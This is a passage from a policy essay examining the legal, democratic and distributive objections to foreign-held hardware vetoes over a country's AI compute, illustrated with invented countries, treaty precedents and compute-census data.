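Russia took over its card payments so that foreigners could no longer stop them. Governments that have never suffered a cut-off might also reject a foreign-held veto, for reasons that have little to do with whether it would work. A lawyer might say that Norland has supreme authority over a data centre on its own soil. A voter might ask why a foreign regulator she can't remove should decide whether the hospital's computers run. A poorer country would object that the few states able to make advanced chips would probably hold the vetoes. A treaty might resolve the legal objection without addressing the other two.

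### What a treaty settles

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, by Richardson, Yi and colleagues, defines sovereignty traditionally as a state's supreme authority within its borders. Under the *territorial principle*, a state can regulate a data centre on its land. Under the *nationality principle*, it can also regulate its own companies abroad, so an American operator in Norland may answer to two governments. A foreign keyholder could exercise a veto by declining to sign a file in her own office, without relying on jurisdiction over anyone in Norland.

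International law is fairly lenient toward this kind of refusal. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that states must not coerce one another over matters each may decide freely, such as its political system. The court did not regard American aid cuts and a trade embargo as breaches of that rule, although it found that the embargo broke a treaty between the two countries. A keyholder that withheld a signature under an agreed procedure would probably be acting lawfully, but it would be much harder to defend a supplier that had hidden the lock in the chips.

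The host state's consent answers most of the remaining legal objection. In 1921 Germany refused to let the steamship Wimbledon carry munitions to Poland through the Kiel Canal, although the Treaty of Versailles had opened the canal to foreign ships. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled against Germany in 1923. It held that a state does not abandon its sovereignty by accepting a treaty that limits what it may do, because the right to make such agreements is "an attribute of State sovereignty".

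Germany had signed that treaty under threat of renewed war, so the case also shows that the law once accepted consent given under such a threat. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) now makes a treaty void if one side obtained it by threatening force, but it has no such rule for economic pressure. A supplier could tell a small country to accept the lock or go without chips, and the resulting treaty would probably be valid.

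Existing treaties also require less of states than a foreign veto over compute would. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency works with the consent of its members and cannot switch off a nuclear plant from abroad. The survey suggests that sharing approval among several governments might make control of chips more acceptable.

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares AI with earlier struggles over oil and draws on the political scientist Stephen Krasner's distinctions between kinds of sovereignty. One kind is control over what crosses a country's borders, which the paper links to European plans for domestic clouds. Krasner also distinguished a state's legal standing to make treaties from its freedom from outside authority at home. By accepting the veto, Norland would use its legal standing to give up some of that freedom.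 This is lawful and quite common, but a government can do it without asking whether its people agree.

### Who can consent for the people

The treaty is supposed to protect Norland's people from their president, but the president normally speaks for Norland abroad and may be able to withdraw its consent. President Carter ended the American defence treaty with Taiwan without asking Congress, and the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by members of Congress in 1979. If Norland's president had the same power, he could lawfully cancel the treaty meant to restrain him.

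Norland's people could consent more directly by adding the veto to their constitution in a referendum, and could require another referendum to remove it. But a popular president may win that vote, as Chad's did in 2005 when he removed the limit on his terms. A safer rule might require two votes with a general election between them. This would slow such a president down, but it would also force later voters to live for years with a choice they might regret.

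Some treaties have given foreign states a right to defend another country's constitution. Under the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee, Britain, Greece and Turkey promised to protect the constitutional order of Cyprus, and each kept the right to act alone if they could not act together. Turkey cited the treaty when it invaded in 1974, after a coup organised by the Greek junta, and its troops are still in the north of the island. A keyholder could similarly respond to a real coup by refusing to sign a licence, then demand something else before signing again, although it could not occupy the country by withholding its signature.

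The outcome was much better in The Gambia. President Yahya Jammeh lost an election in December 2016 and refused to leave office. The winner, Adama Barrow, took his oath at the Gambian embassy in Senegal on 19 January 2017. As president, he could consent to foreign intervention, which Jammeh would not do, and he asked for help. West African troops entered the country, and Jammeh left two days later.

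That solution depends on having an elected winner. If Norland's president cancels the election, nobody can claim to have won it, and in a slow executive coup he may have won the last one fairly. The treaty could instead name domestic bodies, such as the supreme court or a third of the legislature, whose request would count as Norland's own. The share of legislators required would have to be small enough to reach even after some were arrested, but large enough that a disgruntled faction could not stop the country's compute.

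### Keyholders whom voters cannot remove

The democratic objection applies even if the treaty is valid. If the people of Norland dislike how their central bank is run, they can eventually elect a parliament that changes its powers. They have no such remedy against a foreign regulator, who answers to other voters or to none. This matters most when the keyholders are wrong. An elected government might lose its compute over a policy its voters support, and those voters could not remove the people who made the decision.

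The obvious defence of having keyholders whom Norland's voters can't remove is that if the voters could remove them, the president could do so in the voters' name. The keyholders are useful because no one in Norland can remove them, but this also makes them unaccountable, and better engineering won't change that. Norland can only limit what they are allowed to decide. It could require them to give public reasons for refusing to sign, and to resume signing after sixty days unless a Norwegian-style ombudsman, a court or the legislature in Norland had backed the refusal. But a president who controlled those bodies could wait sixty days.

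Nobody seems to have published a survey of whether people think foreigners should be able to stop their country's AI compute, and the closest polls cover other questions. In July 2026, YouGov put three statements to a nationally representative sample of Americans for Bondi Partners (2026), after a neutral introduction about the electricity, water and land that data centres use. Of those surveyed, 26% favoured building more AI data centres in allied countries such as Australia, 32% were against it and 42% took no position. Keeping AI infrastructure on American soil, even if that meant more data centres near American communities, was favoured by 36% and opposed by 25%.

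TechInformed's *U.S. citizens most opposed to data centers, poll finds* reports a Public First poll in 15 large countries that asked about building data centres, not who controls them. Support ranged from 26% in the United States to 65% in India and 74% in Nigeria. The Lowy Institute's *Foreign technology* page records that in 2019, 44% of Australians wanted their government's first priority to be protecting them from intrusion by foreign states. Business surveys show more concern about dependence. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), 61% of 241 chief information officers in Western Europe told the research firm Gartner that geopolitics would make them shift towards local cloud providers. But these are managers choosing suppliers, so their answers are little evidence of what voters would accept in return for protection against a coup.

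### Where the compute is

The distributive objection depends on facts that researchers can count. For *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins searched the websites and customer interfaces of three large American and three large Chinese cloud providers in October 2023. They listed every *cloud region* (a cluster of connected data centres in one area) and noted which of Nvidia's main AI chips customers could use there. They also interviewed ten experts.

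They found 187 regions in 39 countries, but only 101 of these regions, in 30 countries, had the AI chips they were looking for. China had 27 and the United States 22, almost as many as everyone else together. Lehdonvirta and his co-authors sorted the world into three groups:

- The "Compute North" consists of 17 countries with chips suited to training AI models. Only the United States and the Netherlands had the H100, which was then the most powerful.
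- The "Compute South" consists of 13 countries, including Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, whose best chip was the V100 from 2017. It is better suited to running models than to training them.
- The "Compute Desert" is everywhere else, including most of the world's poor countries.

The same researchers published a new census in June 2025 that added three European providers. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports most of the new figures.

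| | October 2023 census | 2025 census |
|---|---|---|
| Providers covered | 6 | 9 |
| Cloud regions | 187 | 225 |
| Regions with AI chips | 101 | 132 |
| Countries with such regions | 30 | 33 |
| Countries able to train models | 17 | 24 |
| AI regions in the United States | 22 | 26 |
| AI regions in China | 27 | 22 |
| AI regions in the European Union | 11 | 27 |

The two columns are not strictly comparable. Argentina, Chile and Peru had V100 chips in the first census, but Brazil is the only South American country in the second, which may reflect a change in what the researchers counted. South Africa is the only African country in either census. Neither census shows how many chips a region has, and both leave out private clusters and most government supercomputers. The experts generally thought American regions had more chips of any given type, so the real gap is probably wider than the counts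 show.

In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) separate the question of where data centres are from the questions of who owns them and who makes their chips. According to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*, American providers run 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese providers 39 and European providers six. At least 61 of the American-run regions must therefore be outside the United States. Chip supply is even more concentrated. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a graphic based on the Oxford research, says American chipmakers supply over 95% of the world's AI accelerators and that only the United States and China have domestic suppliers.

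Among projects outside the United States that were reported to involve AI, Richardson and colleagues found that American companies operated 56% by investment value, compared with 19% for domestic companies. These shares are rough because the researchers could not identify an operator for another 25%.

No 2026 edition of the Oxford census seems to have appeared. The OECD now collects similar data automatically, but warns that its figures don't show the number of chips either. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed projects, found more infrastructure projects announced in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. The Middle East and East Asia accounted for over 80% of the investment it tracked. New compute is therefore spreading mostly to countries that can already afford it.

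For a veto, who makes the chips matters more than where the data centres are, because in the designs described earlier the manufacturer installs the list of keyholders during assembly. A country could build its own data centre and hire its own operator, and someone else could still have chosen who can stop the centre from running.

### The charge of digital colonialism

Michael Kwet's *Digital colonialism* (2019), which takes South Africa as its main case, compares American companies' control of software, hardware and networks with the colonial powers' control of railways and ports. Kwet argues that whoever designs the infrastructure can collect rent from its users, watch them, and shape what they do. He wants technology that puts control directly in people's hands, and a chip that stops working unless foreigners approve would do nearly the opposite.

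In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias argue that companies now appropriate data from everyday life much as empires once appropriated land and minerals, and that this happens to people in rich countries too. Their argument applies to a veto only indirectly, because a licence check need not extract any data. A lock that also reported where a chip was and what it was doing would be closer to what they describe.

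Abeba Birhane's *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) deals more directly with the kind of dependence a veto would create. Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, argues that imported AI suits African problems badly, holds back local products, and leaves the continent dependent on Western software and infrastructure. *Data Epistemologies, The Coloniality of Power, and Resistance* (2019), by the Mexico-based scholar Paola Ricaurte, focuses more on whose knowledge counts. Her argument suggests a problem for keyholders, who would have to judge whether another country's election was good enough. If they all came from rich democracies, they might mistake an unfamiliar constitution for a power grab, or overlook a real power grab that followed familiar forms.

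In January 2019, the Indian industrialist Mukesh Ambani invoked Gandhi in calling for a movement against "data colonisation". His company, Reliance, had a large telecoms business and stood to gain if Indian data stayed in India. That June, India, Indonesia and South Africa acted on similar concerns when they declined to join a declaration on the digital economy at the G20 summit in Osaka.

A veto meant to protect people from their own government also has an uncomfortable precedent. Before ending its occupation of Cuba, the United States made Cuba formally consent to the Platt Amendment of 1901, which gave Washington a right to intervene for the stated purpose of maintaining "a government adequate for the protection of life, property, and individual liberty". American forces occupied Cuba again from 1906 to 1909, and the right lasted until 1934.

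### Doubts about the term

Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang argue in *Decolonization Is Not a Metaphor* (2012) that decolonisation means returning Indigenous land, and that using the word for other causes makes it easier to avoid doing so. They were not writing about AI, but their objection applies to anyone who calls a software licence colonial. Densua Mumford accepts the idea of data colonialism in *Data colonialism: compelling and useful, but whither epistemes?* (2022), but asks what has become of colonised people's own ways of knowing.

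The term can also hide who is doing what. Richardson and colleagues found that Chinese companies were the only identified source of operator-linked investment in eight countries, and American companies in 26. Chinese operators are concentrated in countries including Ghana, Zambia and Bangladesh. An account of a single American empire doesn't fit these countries well, and it leaves out governments that play suppliers off against each other.

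A would-be autocrat may also find this language useful. Hawkins and her co-authors note that arguments for digital sovereignty range from autocratic claims about the primacy of the state to democracies' wish to be free from foreign interference. Norland's president could quote Kwet while jailing the people Kwet wants to empower. The complaint could still be true, but keyholders and citizens would need to ask whether he wanted control for Norland's people or only for himself.

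Other critics doubt the remedy. Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, distinguishes strong sovereignty, in which every part of a country's AI is domestic, from weak sovereignty, in which trusted allies control some of it. He fears that pursuing strong sovereignty will encourage an arms race and favour military uses over public ones. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which countries map their dependencies and diversify their suppliers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that for countries behind the frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than sovereignty. Such a country might reasonably accept a foreign veto in exchange for getting good chips sooner.

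### What governments have put their names to

Official documents defend sovereignty in general terms but say very little about locks. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, describes the AI summit India hosted in February 2026 as the fourth in its series and the first in the Global South. The declaration (Ministry of External Affairs, India, 2026) promises shared understanding "while respecting national sovereignty". It calls access to AI resources critical to enabling all countries to develop and use AI, and takes note of a "voluntary and non-binding" charter to spread those resources. Ninety countries endorsed the declaration, including the United States, China, Russia and Iran. Since all four could accept the text, it is little guide to what any of them would accept in a binding treaty.

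BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, adopted a separate statement on the global governance of AI in July 2025, according to its leaders' declaration (BRICS, 2025). CADE's *BRICS Leaders Agree on Joint Approach to Technology, Finance, and Global Challenges* describes the summit's programme as an alternative vision for digital governance. African governments asked for sovereign computing capacity in the declaration they adopted in Kigali in April 2025.

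In *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World*, Chavez (2024) compared governments' projects and found that governments don't always make clear what they mean by sovereignty. Many wanted to protect a language or attract investment, but some feared losing access to foreign AI. Australia's national science agency warned that foreign models might become "too costly, inaccessible or abruptly changed in some way". A government with that fear would want a very good reason to buy chips designed so that a foreign party could disable them.

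### Answers tested on a small country

Suppose Belmora, another invented country, has three million people, no chip industry and one data centre with 2,000 imported chips. It rents the rest of its compute from foreign cloud companies, which can already cut off that access by closing its account. A lock would therefore add a new vulnerability only to the 2,000 chips at home.

Belmora might ask for a *reciprocal veto*, under which it would also hold a key to the rich countries' compute. With five members, one key each and a quorum of four, any two members could block another. Belmora would formally be their equal, but it might be afraid to refuse a country that bought most of its exports, while that country could refuse Belmora with little risk. Reciprocity would still help, because a rule that applied to everyone would be harder to tailor to Belmora. A country with no compute would do even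 better, since it would gain a key without exposing anything to a veto. Rich countries would have little reason to offer such a country a key, unless they wanted keyholders with no AI industry of their own to favour.

Frazier proposes a looser kind of reciprocity. Countries would share technology by default and gain access to more advanced systems as they accepted more transparency, and anyone who withheld technology would have to justify it. This would suit Belmora better than a cap on its imports. But Belmora would have few advanced systems to share in return, so the terms would still depend on what the richer members chose to ask.

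*Regional keyholders* might be easier to accept. Belmorans may trust their neighbours more than Washington or Beijing, and a regional body would know more about their politics. But the neighbouring presidents might protect one another, and a body that worked by consensus could not refuse Belmora's president if he had a seat on it. The BRICS *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document* (2026) lists consensus among the group's principles. The region would also have to persuade a foreign manufacturer to install only its keys, which might require its members to buy chips together.

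*Programmable Sovereignty* argues that countries other than the United States and China should pool enough compute to make their dependence reversible. If Belmora's neighbours kept its hospitals running from a shared data centre during a refusal, the keyholders could stop the president's chips with less harm to patients. The neighbours could also end that help, but Belmora would depend on several governments instead of one.

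A *guaranteed baseline* is the minimum amount of computing that nobody can switch off. The table compares three rules for measuring it, applied to Belmora and to a large country with 300 million people and two million chips.

| Chips that always keep running | Belmora | Large country |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 per country | 1,000 (50%) | 1,000 (0.05%) |
| 10% of each country's chips | 200 (10%) | 200,000 (10%) |
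| One for every 3,000 people | 1,000 (50%) | 100,000 (5%) |

An equal percentage would guarantee the large country a hundred times as many chips as Belmora started with, while an equal number would leave the large country's hospitals with almost nothing. A rule based on population looks best because it gives every patient the same protection. But it also leaves both presidents the same computing power per citizen for surveillance and control, so Belmora's president would keep half his chips during a power grab.

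A *sunset clause* would end the veto after perhaps ten years unless Belmora renewed it. To be worth much, the clause would have to cover every chip in the country, because the original chips would be obsolete by then and their replacements would have new locks. Suppliers could still make renewal a condition of the next delivery, which Belmora would find much harder to refuse than a country with its own chipmakers would. A president could also wait for the veto to expire, as Guatemala's president did with the mandate of the country's anti-corruption commission.

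The keyholders could also review only the *largest workloads*. If only jobs using more than 10,000 chips needed approval, Belmora would be exempt and the main burden would fall on rich countries. This answers the distributive objection almost completely, but leaves Belmora's citizens with no protection. Even in large countries, a president could stay under the threshold by running an existing model as many small jobs. Training may be possible this way too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a RAND analysis in which a developer could in theory hide the training of BLOOM, an open language model, by splitting it into 58 smaller jobs.

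### A veto over Washington or over Belmora

The charge of colonialism largely does not apply to MacAskill's plan, under which allies could stop data centres in the United States. American companies design most of the chips, the United States would have 52% of the votes, and nobody would think that New Zealand was colonising it. The legal and democratic objections remain, because American voters, like Belmorans, could not remove a Dutch keyholder. But the United States could refuse the treaty or demand a great deal for signing it, whereas Belmora might have to choose between locked chips and no chips.

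The foreigners' reasons for wanting a veto would differ as well. Richardson and colleagues cite an estimate by Synergy Research Group that the United States has 54% of the world's computing capacity. A president who used that capacity to seize power could threaten other countries, which would therefore have a claim to some protection. A power grab in Belmora would mainly hurt Belmorans, so foreign keyholders would be acting almost entirely on behalf of people who had not chosen them. That needs a stronger justification and clearer consent.

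A veto over Belmora would also be much easier to impose and misuse than one over the United States. Keyholders could refuse Belmora a licence over a fishing dispute with little harm to themselves, while allies might hesitate to refuse the United States even during a coup. The objections are therefore strongest where suppliers could most easily impose their terms. Rich countries could make the offer more credible by putting their own compute under the same rules first. If they were unwilling, Belmora would have good reason to suspect that the lock had a purpose other than preventing coups.
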